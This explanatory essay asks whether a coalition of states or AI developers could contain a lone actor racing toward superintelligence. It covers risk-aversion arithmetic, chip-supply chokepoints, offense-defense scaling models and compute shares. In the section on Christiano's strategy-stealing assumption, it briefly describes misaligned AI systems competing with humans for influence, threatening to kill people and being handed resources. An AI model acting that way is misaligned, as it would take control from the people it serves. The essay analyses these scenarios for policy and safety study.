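# Can a risk-averse coalition contain a lone AI racer? Offense, defense, chokepoints and preventive force

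## The coalition, the holdout and what containment requires

In debates over advanced AI, containment means keeping an actor that races for the technology from gaining power over everyone else or causing a catastrophe. The coalition is a group of states or developers that have agreed to limit advanced AI, share it or pursue it jointly. It seeks to contain a holdout, an actor that either never joined the agreement or joined it and secretly breaks it. The main concern is superintelligence, AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Whoever first controlled such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. A system that nobody controlled could harm both the coalition and the holdout.

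Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, drafted a detailed plan for one such coalition in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a group of states that bans AI training above a set scale and tracks the chips needed for it. In late 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a joint American and Chinese pause would have a holdout problem on their estimates, because without global enforcement the next closest actor would take the lead, probably within a couple of years.

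No coalition of this kind exists. In September 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments agreed only to talk, in a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

### Why most actors might take a guaranteed share

The case for expecting a large coalition starts from how people value resources. A risk-averse actor values each additional unit less than the last, and so prefers a sure share to a gamble with the same average payoff. A risk-neutral actor values every unit equally and takes any gamble with a higher average payoff. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to have cautious preferences, gives the example of a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble averages $50, so a risk-neutral actor takes it, while a sufficiently risk-averse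 one takes the $40. Some actors value each additional unit more than the last, and would accept gambles that lose on average. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* calls them convex and describes humans as mostly the opposite.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue that most actors would gain from an insurance-like scheme that redistributes part of the winnings from superintelligence, because nobody knows who will build it first and most actors have fairly rapidly diminishing returns to wealth. They calculate that 5% of world output would pay every person $40,000 a year once the economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, which takes about six doublings. They think returns to power plausibly diminish in the same way, since most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling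 none. That example concerns private individuals, so it is weaker evidence about governments and company founders, whose careers select for wanting power over others. Bostrom and colleagues themselves expect some actors to take large gambles.

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the argument most sharply. In his talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), and again in an essay of the same title, he asked what happens to the incentive to grab resources when AI multiplies the total a thousandfold. Drexler uses diagrams, so the numbers here are added for illustration. Two actors each hold 0.5 of a total of 1, which then grows to 1,000. Each actor's gain is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its final holding to its initial one, a standard way of expressing diminishing returns. An equal split gives each actor 500 and a gain of ln(500/0.5), or 6.91. An actor that seizes 90% ends with 900 and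 a gain of ln(900/0.5), or 7.50.

Now suppose the bid for 90% can fail, and that failure leaves the bidder where it began, at 0.5, with a gain of zero. If p is the chance of winning, the bid beats the equal split only when 7.50 × p exceeds 6.91, so p has to be above about 92%. A risk-neutral actor counts units, so it compares 899.5 × p with 499.5 and gambles when p is above about 56%. Drexler adds that trying to take nearly everything provokes conflict that wouldn't otherwise occur, which lowers the value of trying further.

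This point is easy to overstate. The gap between taking 50% and taking 90% is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, however large the total becomes. Growth only makes that gap a smaller share of the total gain. If resources grow by half, an equal split is worth 0.41 and a 90% share is worth 0.99, so the larger share more than doubles the gain. If resources grow a thousandfold, the same 0.59 adds only about 9% to the gain from an equal split.

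Drexler concedes the point in a footnote. He compares someone on $100,000 a year, who might stay there or rise to $200,000, with someone choosing between $100 million and $200 million. A logarithmic function assigns the same value to both doublings, yet most people would care far more about the first. He concludes that the value of an outcome depends on where the decision-maker stands when choosing, and that his argument requires leaders to face a single decision about the whole transformation. A government that decides year by year, always measuring from its latest position, would be just as tempted each time.

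The result also depends on how much a loser keeps. If a failed bid still left the bidder with a tenth of the enlarged total, the logarithmic actor would gamble at a 73% chance of winning, whether resources grew tenfold or a millionfold. Growth discourages gambling only if the loser forfeits most of it. A coalition that promised to be generous even to failed racers would therefore weaken the incentive that Drexler relies on.

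Drexler later put the choice facing great powers into a payoff matrix in *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay mainly about pressing a reluctant rival into a settlement that benefits both sides. The first number in each cell is power A's payoff and the second is power B's.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| A seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

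Drexler holds that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. Taken literally, however, his payoffs make racing the better choice whatever the other side does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Against a cooperative rival, racing earns 100 and cooperating earns 95. Against a rival that races, cooperating earns −100, while racing is worth zero on average if mutual racing amounts to a coin flip. Cooperation becomes the better choice only if a lone bid for domination can fail. With a chance p of success, the bid is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds 95 only when p is above 97.5%. The matrix therefore supports cooperation only if containment keeps a lone racer's chance of success below 97.5%.

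The 97.5% threshold is only as reliable as the value of 95 assigned to cooperation. Drexler bases the narrow gap between 95 and 100 on material welfare, and he notes that this may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil. If a state that prized those things valued cooperation at 60, the threshold would fall to 80%.

### Caution about losing and caution about danger

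People can favor a cautious AI policy for unrelated reasons. Some have a concave utility function and want to avoid ending up with nothing, while others, including Scher and colleagues, think advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Scher and colleagues base their case on estimates that put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and it doesn't depend on whether a government values its second trillion dollars less than its first.

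The distinction matters because a holdout can be cautious in one sense and bold in the other. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good" and rejected anything that would "control or stifle" it, though he added that some bad elements needed watching. These remarks are optimistic about the technology, but they aren't evidence of whether he would give up a guaranteed half for a gamble on the whole.

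Distrust can also give a risk-averse actor a reason to race. *Risk-Averse AIs* states that a would-be rebel whose utility levels off as its wealth grows can be bought off only if it thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in rebelling. A state offered half of a future abundance has to judge the coalition's promise in the same way. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. An actor who believes this may dread the outcome but still see nothing to gain by stopping.

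The table uses Drexler's thousandfold example to show how much each of these beliefs affects a holdout's decision. It gives the chance of winning above which a bid for 90% is worth the risk.

| What the holdout believes | Logarithmic utility | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| It would surely receive its half, and a failed bid leaves it at 0.5 | 92% | 56% |
| As above, but a failed bid still leaves it a tenth of the enlarged total | 73% | 50% |
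| As in the first row, but the coalition has only a 60% chance of honoring the half share | 55% | 33% |
| As in the first row, but racing carries a 10% risk of catastrophe that sharing avoids | No chance is high enough | 62% |

The third row assumes that a broken promise leaves the holdout at 0.5, and the fourth row assumes the same of a catastrophe. The second assumption greatly understates how bad a catastrophe would be. It is needed because the logarithmic function, though sensible for valuing shares, can't usefully value extinction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strictly logarithmic actor would refuse any project with the slightest chance of extinction, including a joint one run by the coalition.

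Even so, a risk-averse holdout that gives the coalition a 40% chance of cheating behaves almost exactly like a risk-neutral one that trusts it. The logarithmic actor drops out of the race altogether if it believes the danger is 10%, while the same belief moves the risk-neutral actor by only six points. Neither moves if it expects the coalition's own project to be equally dangerous. Evidence about AI risk could therefore win over a risk-averse optimist, and credible guarantees could win over a distrustful state, but a confident risk-neutral actor responds to little except worse odds. All of these percentages are the holdout's own estimates, so an actor that overrates its chances will gamble when a better-informed one would not.

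### Three kinds of holdout

How a coalition can worsen those odds depends on who the holdout is. Scher and colleagues name two threats to their agreement: countries that stay outside it, and covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined. The first group needs to be divided further, because containing a small state that buys its chips abroad is very different from containing a nuclear-armed power that makes its own.

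The small importer depends on a handful of foreign companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain for AI chips. ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. A small state without suppliers of its own has to buy chips, smuggle them or rent computing power in someone else's data center. It also has few ways to retaliate if the coalition escalates.

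A nuclear-armed great power with its own chip industry can keep making chips after imports stop, even if they are fewer or worse, and any attack on its data centers risks nuclear war. Scher and colleagues largely assume this holdout away by making the United States and China both founding members and relying on their combined influence to draw in everyone else. If either stayed out, the plan would lose that influence. The two countries are far from such an arrangement today. VOA reports that Washington restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200 processors. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen are a reminder that the great power outside a future coalition could be the one that leads in AI, in which case a coalition of most states might still lack most of the world's AI capability.

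A coalition has to find a hidden project inside a member state before it can stop it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalog of 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, treats covert projects as a separate target for verification. Koopmanschap and Barten measure computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip. They find that data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable when nobody is trying to hide them. When a state actively conceals a site, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Electricity use might not reveal the site, either. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts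 and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much.

A project of that size would be tiny compared with the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, but it could quickly exceed the limit in the proposed agreement, in which Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so 10,000 of them running at 40% of that rate would pass the limit in about three days.

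Suspicion of a hidden project can do damage even if no such project exists. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. If the coalition cannot reassure its members that no one is cheating, some of them may become holdouts too.

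### The means of containment

A coalition can try to contain a holdout in four ways. Denial withholds what the holdout needs to build advanced AI: chips, the machines that make them, trained models and skilled researchers. Defense leaves the holdout free to build advanced AI but protects others from what it could do with it, for instance by securing computer networks or preparing for engineered diseases. Deterrence discourages the holdout from racing through penalties or threats, from economic sanctions to a standing threat to sabotage its AI projects. Force removes the holdout's ability to build advanced AI by seizing or destroying its data centers and chip plants. A coalition may use force preventively, against a holdout that could become dangerous later, or pre-emptively, against one that it believes is about to attack.

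## What the offense-defense balance measures and how it changes with scale

Whether defense can contain a holdout depends on how hard it is to attack compared with defending, which scholars of international security call the offense-defense balance. Early writers applied the term to armies capturing territory, but it now also covers contests such as those between hackers and network defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the balance depends on the attacker's objective, the form of conflict and the actors involved. A holdout could therefore have an advantage in breaking into computers but none in seizing land.

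### Jervis's two variables and the cost ratio

Jervis gave offense-defense theory its modern form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe, so that all of them arm even if none wants a war. Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether offense or defense has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons and deployments from defensive ones. A peaceful state can fortify its border without alarming anyone if defense has the advantage and the difference is visible, but if offense has the advantage and the weapons and deployments look alike, it can't protect itself without appearing to threaten its neighbors. Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (1997) sums up the theory's central claim that competition between states becomes fiercer when technology,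 geography or politics makes attacking cheaper and more effective.

Tools that search software for security flaws are hard to classify as offensive or defensive, because they help both defenders who fix the flaws and attackers who exploit them. A coalition that built up such tools purely for protection could not easily prove it.

Jervis thought offense could be easier in two senses. Money spent on attacking might achieve more than money spent on defending, or the side that moved first might gain an advantage. The political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for treating first-strike advantage as a separate concept, and most scholars now do. Either advantage can exist without the other. For example, a state might gain a great deal by destroying an enemy's aircraft on the ground in a surprise attack, even if conquering that enemy would cost far more than resisting conquest.

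Glaser and Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the defender has deployed $1 billion worth of forces and the attacker needs $3 billion worth to beat them, the ratio is 3:1. A higher ratio favors the defender.

This ratio may change as both sides spend more. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones defined it as fixed for an era's technology, and gave an example in which $3 million of offense is just enough to beat $1 million of defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this definition implies $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million, which may be false. Glaser and Kaufmann's version avoids the problem by tying the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, so it can change as the defender spends more. Both definitions assume that an attack either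 succeeds or fails with certainty. That assumption suits the capture of a city better than a campaign of cyberattacks, which might disable a tenth of a power grid or half of it.

### Contest success functions

Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the single ratio with a contest success function, E[S] = F(A, D), which gives the expected success of an attack, E[S], as a function of the attacker's investment, A, and the defender's investment, D. Success might mean square miles captured, computers disabled or simply victory. Investment might mean money, military capability or the well-being each side gives up.

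They then derive two measures of the balance from this function. Ratio-for-success starts from a chosen level of success, S*, and asks how little the attacker could spend to expect it:

R(D) = D / (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

If the defender spends 90 and the attacker needs to spend 10 to succeed, the ratio-for-success is 9. A higher ratio means an easier attack, which is the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's convention.

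Success-from-a-ratio measures how well the attacker does when the ratio between the two sides' spending is fixed. If the defender spends R* times as much as the attacker, the measure is F(D/R*, D). It is more useful for a coalition that knows roughly what share of the world's resources it controls and wants to know how safe that share makes it.

Both measures can change as D grows, even if the proportion between the two sides stays the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the change offensive scaling if growth on both sides helps the attacker, and defensive scaling if it helps the defender. They expect offensive-then-defensive scaling in several kinds of conflict, with growth helping the attacker at first and the defender later.

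### Why more troops can help either side

The first example is a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at many points along a front, and the defender can't predict which it will choose. The defender's best strategy is therefore to spread its troops evenly, while the attacker masses its troops at a few points. Defenders have a local advantage because they can stay behind cover, so the attacker has to outnumber them wherever it hopes to break through, by three to one according to a traditional rule of thumb. The number of troops that can usefully fight in one place is also limited, because crowded troops get in each other's way and become an easy target for artillery.

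For their charts, Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the front has 10 points and that each defender can stop two attackers. One unit of troops is the most that can fight at one point. Suppose each side has one unit. The defender puts a tenth of a unit at each point, and the attacker sends its whole unit to one of them. The defenders there stop 0.2 of a unit, and the other 0.8 gets through. With two units each, 1.2 units get through. With four each, the amount falls back to 0.8, and with five each, nothing gets through, because every point now has enough defenders to stop the largest force that can attack it.

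The military theorist Basil Liddell Hart argued similarly in 1960 that a defender needs a certain number of troops for each stretch of front and is easy to break through with fewer. Stephen Biddle and colleagues found the same pattern in 1991 using a far more complicated model with several dozen parameters. The agreement between a simple model and a detailed one suggests that the result doesn't depend on the simplifications, though both are still models.

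Two examples come from the Second World War. France's Maginot Line covered part of its eastern border but didn't extend along the Belgian one, partly because of the cost, and Germany attacked through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defenders would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources. In 1944 the Allies used disinformation to make Germany spread its troops across many possible landing sites, then landed in Normandy with far more troops than the defenders had there. Germany could have held every plausible beach more comfortably if both sides had had much larger forces, while the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both had had much smaller ones. Both examples depend on guesses about what would have happened, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

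Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four properties that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- **Local defense superiority.** If the defender covers one way in as fully as possible, an attack there achieves almost nothing.
- **Defensive saturation.** Above some level of spending, the defender covers every way in as fully as possible.
- **Gap exploitation.** At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to find at least one way in that the defender has covered much less thoroughly.
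- **Aggregative success.** The whole attack achieves almost nothing if it fails everywhere, but it achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

With no investment on either side, the attacker achieves nothing. As both sides spend more, the attacker begins to find gaps and needs only one to succeed. Once the defender reaches saturation, no gaps remain and the attacker's success falls back to zero. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a conflict that lacks one of them might still follow the same pattern.

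### Why missile defense is different

Missile defense probably lacks saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. If the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the missiles, the expected number of hits is

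E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles and D the number of interceptors. Suppose that P is one half, every surviving missile hits, and each side fires the same number. Ten missiles then produce five hits and 1,000 produce 500. The proportion getting through never changes, so growth on both sides always helps the attacker.

To escape this pattern, the defender would have to fill the sky around the ship so completely that no missile could pass. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible, even with unlimited interceptors, because the interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. Saturation seems more plausible with drones, which can hover, coordinate and each attack several targets in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it far from certain.

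Having many more interceptors than the attacker has missiles still helps the defender. With nine interceptors for each missile, only one missile in 512 gets through on the same assumptions, so an attack with 1,000 missiles produces about two hits. At the same ratio, an attack with 10,000 missiles produces about 20. If each missile carried a nuclear warhead, the damage would be severe even though the defender had stopped 99.8% of them.

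### Software flaws and a nine-to-one majority

The second of Garfinkel and Dafoe's main models concerns zero days, flaws in software that its developers and users don't know about. Attackers and defenders search the same software. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't. If the software contains N flaws and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the attacker can expect

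E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first term is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed N. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed any given one. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws during the contest, and that each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last.

In a system with 100 flaws, if both sides make an effort of 10, the attacker finds 10 flaws and the defender misses 90% of those, which leaves the attacker with 9. At 50 each, the attacker expects 25, the most it can get when both sides make equal efforts. At 90 each, it is back to 9 because the defender also finds almost all the flaws, and at 100 each it gets none.

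Now suppose that the defender is a coalition with nine times the holdout's resources. The table compares this majority with an equal contest.

| Attacker's effort | Flaws expected against an equal defender | Flaws expected against a defender with nine times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 12 | 10.56 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At the lowest level of effort, having nine times the attacker's resources makes almost no difference. The coalition finds 9 of 100 flaws, and the holdout will probably find one of the other 91. When both sides grow fivefold, the coalition's effort reaches 45, still nine times the holdout's, but the expected number of flaws that the holdout finds and the coalition misses triples to 2.75. When the holdout's effort is 10 and the coalition's is 90, that number is still one. It reaches zero only when the coalition's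 effort reaches 100.

An expected count of one flaw also understates the danger if a single flaw is enough for an attack. If each side finds exactly the number of flaws the model predicts, a holdout with an effort of 10 against the coalition's 90 has about a 67% chance of finding at least one that the coalition missed. At 5 against 45, the chance is about 98%. But a real operation may need several flaws. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which Garfinkel and Dafoe attribute to the United States and Israel, used four zero days in Windows.

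In this model, a defender's safety depends on how much of the system it has covered, and its share of total spending matters only insofar as it pays for that coverage. A defender that makes an effort of 100 is safe from an attacker that makes an effort of 1,000, because it has left no gaps to find. But a coalition with 90% of the world's resources isn't safe if it spends them on something else. If it measures its security by its share of resources, it could feel safest just as growth on both sides is making the holdout more dangerous.

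In the ground model, a majority can be enough without complete coverage. On a front of 10 points, a defender with a two-to-one local advantage and nine times the attacker's troops stops the attack at every level of investment. Even if the attacker sends its whole army to one point, it meets a defending force nine-tenths as large, which is more than enough with that advantage. On a front of 100 points, the same majority isn't always enough. An attacker with 3 units against 27 gets 1.38 units through, and the defender is secure only once it has 50. A majority therefore protects best when there are few ways in and a partial defense at each one still helps. Neither condition holds in the software model, where a side has either found a flaw or hasn't.

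### What the software model leaves out

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat everyone who wants a flaw fixed as a single defender. A coalition of governments and companies would act like one only if its members coordinated their searches and shared what they found. Suppose nine members each put in enough effort to find 10 of the 100 flaws in the same software, but search independently. Some will find the same flaws, so together they find about 61 instead of 90, and a holdout making the same effort as one member can expect to find 3.9 unfixed flaws instead of one. If members also keep their discoveries to themselves, each fixes only 10 flaws, and the holdout can expect to find 9 that still work against any given member, the same as if that member were defending alone. Governments have a reason to keep such secrets, since many are believed to stockpile zero days for their own operations.

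The number of flaws matters just as much. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, a holdout with an effort of 10 against 90 would expect to find 9.91 flaws that the defender had missed, so the majority's effort would give almost no protection. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that real software has so many flaws that attackers are unlikely to have found the particular ones defenders fix, so defensive searching achieves little. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the most sophisticated study of the question, by the RAND Corporation, supports his claim but doesn't settle it. Their own model agrees with Rescorla at low levels of effort but not at high ones. A defender doesn't know how many flaws it has yet to find, so it can't easily tell which part of the curve it is on.

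New code also introduces flaws, so a defender that reached saturation would have to keep finding them faster than programmers added them. If the last few flaws were much harder to find than the first, saturation could require far more effort than the model implies, although Garfinkel and Dafoe found that diminishing returns didn't remove the basic pattern.

Overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the coalition. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that highly optimized automated tools might find more of the same flaws than human researchers do, which would help the defender. In the extreme case where both sides' tools find flaws in exactly the same order, the side that makes the greater effort finds everything the other does, so a coalition with even a slight majority leaves the holdout with no flaws that the coalition hasn't also found. Whether a majority of AI capability is enough in this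 domain could therefore depend on how similar the two sides' systems are. A holdout would have an incentive to build tools that search differently, or to look in places the coalition had neglected.

AI matters to these calculations mainly because it is easy to copy. Technological progress can create new forms of conflict, as computers did, or change what a given investment achieves, as machine guns and barbed wire did before the First World War. Garfinkel and Dafoe emphasize that progress can also increase the amount each side invests. Running ten times as many copies of a program may cost little, and the cost tends to fall as computing becomes cheaper, whereas an army can't easily recruit ten times as many soldiers. Progress in AI could therefore move both sides along the curve much faster than earlier technologies did, through the period that favors attackers and perhaps beyond it.

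### Whether there is a balance to measure

The models assume that the offense-defense balance is real and can in principle be measured. Both assumptions are controversial. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes a theoretical debate that has reached an impasse. Critics say that nobody can measure a ratio between the investments of two sides that haven't fought. Some researchers have turned to more concrete measures, such as attackers' casualties for each defender lost, but they can only calculate these after a war. Scholars also disagree about what to include. Some count only technology, while others add geography, the size of forces, diplomacy and even military skill, which makes the balance close to a list of everything that affects who wins. Lynn-Jones defends the theory against many of the standard criticisms but acknowledges that the debates over definition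 and measurement continue.

The political scientist Keir Lieber has challenged the idea that particular technologies favor attack or defense. He pointed out that defenders also need mobility to reinforce threatened points and counterattack, and that attackers need firepower to break through. Theorists had generally held that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber also examined Prussia's wars of unification between 1864 and 1871 and Germany's decisions to attack in 1914 and 1939, and concluded that in each case leaders went to war to improve their country's position and used whatever technology they had. He argued that even fortifications can serve aggression, since they free troops to attack elsewhere.

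Blagden accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that the balance is unimportant. He argues that the motives for war come from politics, and that the balance affects whether a state with such motives thinks it can succeed with acceptable losses. The balance depends on geography as much as on equipment. The German army that overran France in 1940 couldn't do the same to Britain, because it would have had to cross the English Channel.

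This more modest version is enough for the question of containment. A holdout that wants to dominate others already has a motive, so its decision to attack depends on how it estimates its chances. The calculations based on Drexler's example showed how high that estimate has to be before a gamble on domination looks better than a guaranteed share. The coalition can lower the estimate by improving its defenses, but only if the holdout notices. Secret defenses might defeat a holdout without deterring it. Blagden cites a distinction between the objective balance, which may determine who wins, and the subjective balance, which determines who attacks.

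Historical evidence on whether the balance shifts much is also limited. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok used data on conflict deaths to question whether an AI could invent technologies that would let it dominate humanity. The death rate shows no clear long-run trend, despite enormous changes in weapons. He also argued that an attacker has good reason to develop defenses against its own inventions, since rivals will probably copy those inventions.

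A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, disputes the use of war deaths to measure the balance. Deaths don't measure how easy wars are to win, and a shift in the balance could raise or lower them. Offensive advantage might cause more wars, while defensive advantage might make each one longer and bloodier, as in the First World War. The reply suggests that territory might be a better measure. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, which would have been impossible 100,000 years ago. The reply also notes that the worst wars have killed a growing share of the world's population. One commenter answered that this may only be because wars now involve more of the world at once. By the commenter's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the local population but barely affected the global death rate.

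The reply's more important point for a coalition is that an average over centuries doesn't protect anyone from a temporary disadvantage. States have conquered or destroyed others during periods when offense was strong, and its later decline didn't help the victims. The software model includes such a period. A coalition with nine times the holdout's resources would eventually be safe if both sides kept growing, but it would first have to survive the stage at which the holdout could expect to find two or three usable flaws. A holdout that understood the curve would have a strong reason to act during that stage.

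### Whether less offensive advantage is always better

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. In the model, the states' welfare follows a U-shaped curve as offensive advantage increases. Welfare is lowest at intermediate levels, so reducing a strong offensive advantage can leave the states worse off. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because modest forces are enough to deter an attack. They do worse when offense has a strong advantage, because war is likely, but the wars tend to be small and quick, with relatively low losses.

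The lowest point of the curve in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* is at an intermediate offensive advantage, where states have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war that breaks out is larger, longer and more destructive. Bressler and colleagues draw examples from the Warring States periods in China and Japan and from the World Wars. If they are right, a coalition that weakened a strong offensive advantage without removing it could leave both sides worse off.

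Garfinkel and Dafoe note Fearon's argument that offensive advantage on land makes the outcome of a war more variable, which might discourage risk-averse leaders from starting one. This effect would restrain a cautious coalition more than a risk-neutral holdout.

The U-shaped curve is weaker support for tolerating offensive advantage in AI than it may appear. The model has two states and no coalition, and strong offensive advantage is tolerable in it because wars are short and take few lives and little equipment. A short war that gave one actor permanent control over all the others would harm the losers indefinitely, even if little was lost in the fighting.

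## How much a majority of AI capability is worth

In the software model, a coalition with nine times the holdout's resources was safe only if it devoted enough of them to finding flaws. On a more hopeful view, a majority can keep roughly its share of influence by doing whatever the minority does on a larger scale, without having to work out the right strategy itself.

### Copying the minority's strategy

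The AI researcher Paul Christiano named the premise behind this view in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019), which considers humans competing with AI systems that don't share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence people can use for whatever they turn out to want.

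The name comes from game theory. In some games an extra move never hurts. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

Christiano's version is about resources and supports an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose a holdout controls 10% of the world's resources and the coalition controls 90%. The coalition could divide into nine groups, each with the same resources as the holdout and using the same strategy. All ten actors are then in the same position and should expect the same share, so the coalition should expect to keep 90%.

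Christiano listed several ways the assumption might fail. The most basic is that people may not learn how to make advanced AI pursue their goals, in which case building it is a good strategy only for someone who doesn't mind what it does. An AI might also threaten to kill people, who couldn't use the same threat against it because it is less fragile. And people may care less about the distant future than an AI does, which Christiano thought would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Wei Dai replied in the comments that a one-time advantage could still deprive humanity of much of the future's value, and that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. In response to Dai, Christiano added that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

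### What a cautious majority can't copy

A human holdout needs food and a habitable planet just as the coalition does, so some of these problems shrink. But the problem of controlling AI gets worse. If neither side knows how to make superintelligence safe, the holdout can still build it and hope it turns out safe, while the coalition can't follow without doing what it was formed to prevent. If the holdout and each of the nine groups ran separate projects, each with an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 65%.

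The coalition might keep its 90% share of influence in such a race and still end up much worse off. Dai noticed that people used the assumption in two senses. The narrow sense concerns only how much influence each side has. The broad sense, which a cautious coalition needs to hold, also implies that the outcome will be acceptable.

Destructive threats are a problem for the same reason. Suppose the coalition has 90 units of resources and the holdout demands 30 of them, threatening an attack that would leave the coalition with 9. If the coalition has logarithmic utility, giving in lowers its utility by ln(90/60), or 0.41, and suffering the attack lowers it by ln(90/9), or 2.30. It therefore does better to give in if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 18%. A risk-neutral coalition would compare a loss of 30 units with a loss of 81, and give in only if it thought the chance was above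 37%. The risk aversion that makes actors willing to share therefore also makes them easier to blackmail. This calculation generously assumes that the holdout never makes another demand.

The coalition could make the same threat in return and has more resources to carry it out. But the threat would have less effect on a holdout that cared less about surviving. With a weapon that would harm both sides, such as an engineered pandemic, the coalition would also have to endanger its own people.

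In Taylor's argument, the majority keeps its share without coordinating, because each group copies the holdout independently. But the coalition's members would have to coordinate to resist threats, because the holdout can threaten them one at a time. A member that gives in saves itself but makes the holdout stronger against the rest.

A majority also has options that a minority can't copy. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler objects to asking whether a technology favors defense, because the question assumes that both sides deploy it on a similar scale. He expects advanced AI to make massive differences in scale feasible, so a coalition could build far more defensive systems than a holdout could build weapons. In the missile and software models, the value of this advantage depended heavily on the kind of attack.

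### Who holds the computing power

The nine-to-one majority in these examples is close to the real split in AI computing power between the rest of the world and China. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had earlier put the two shares at about 75% and 15% among the large systems in its dataset. But if the United States were the holdout, everyone else together would have 28%, less than two-fifths as much as the United States.

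Smuggling makes China's share uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total. If the 10% figure excludes all of these chips, China's actual share would be closer to 15%, and everyone else's advantage would be less than sixfold. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves out the many chips that Chinese customers can legally rent in other countries.

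China's own chip production won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, which makes the country's leading AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

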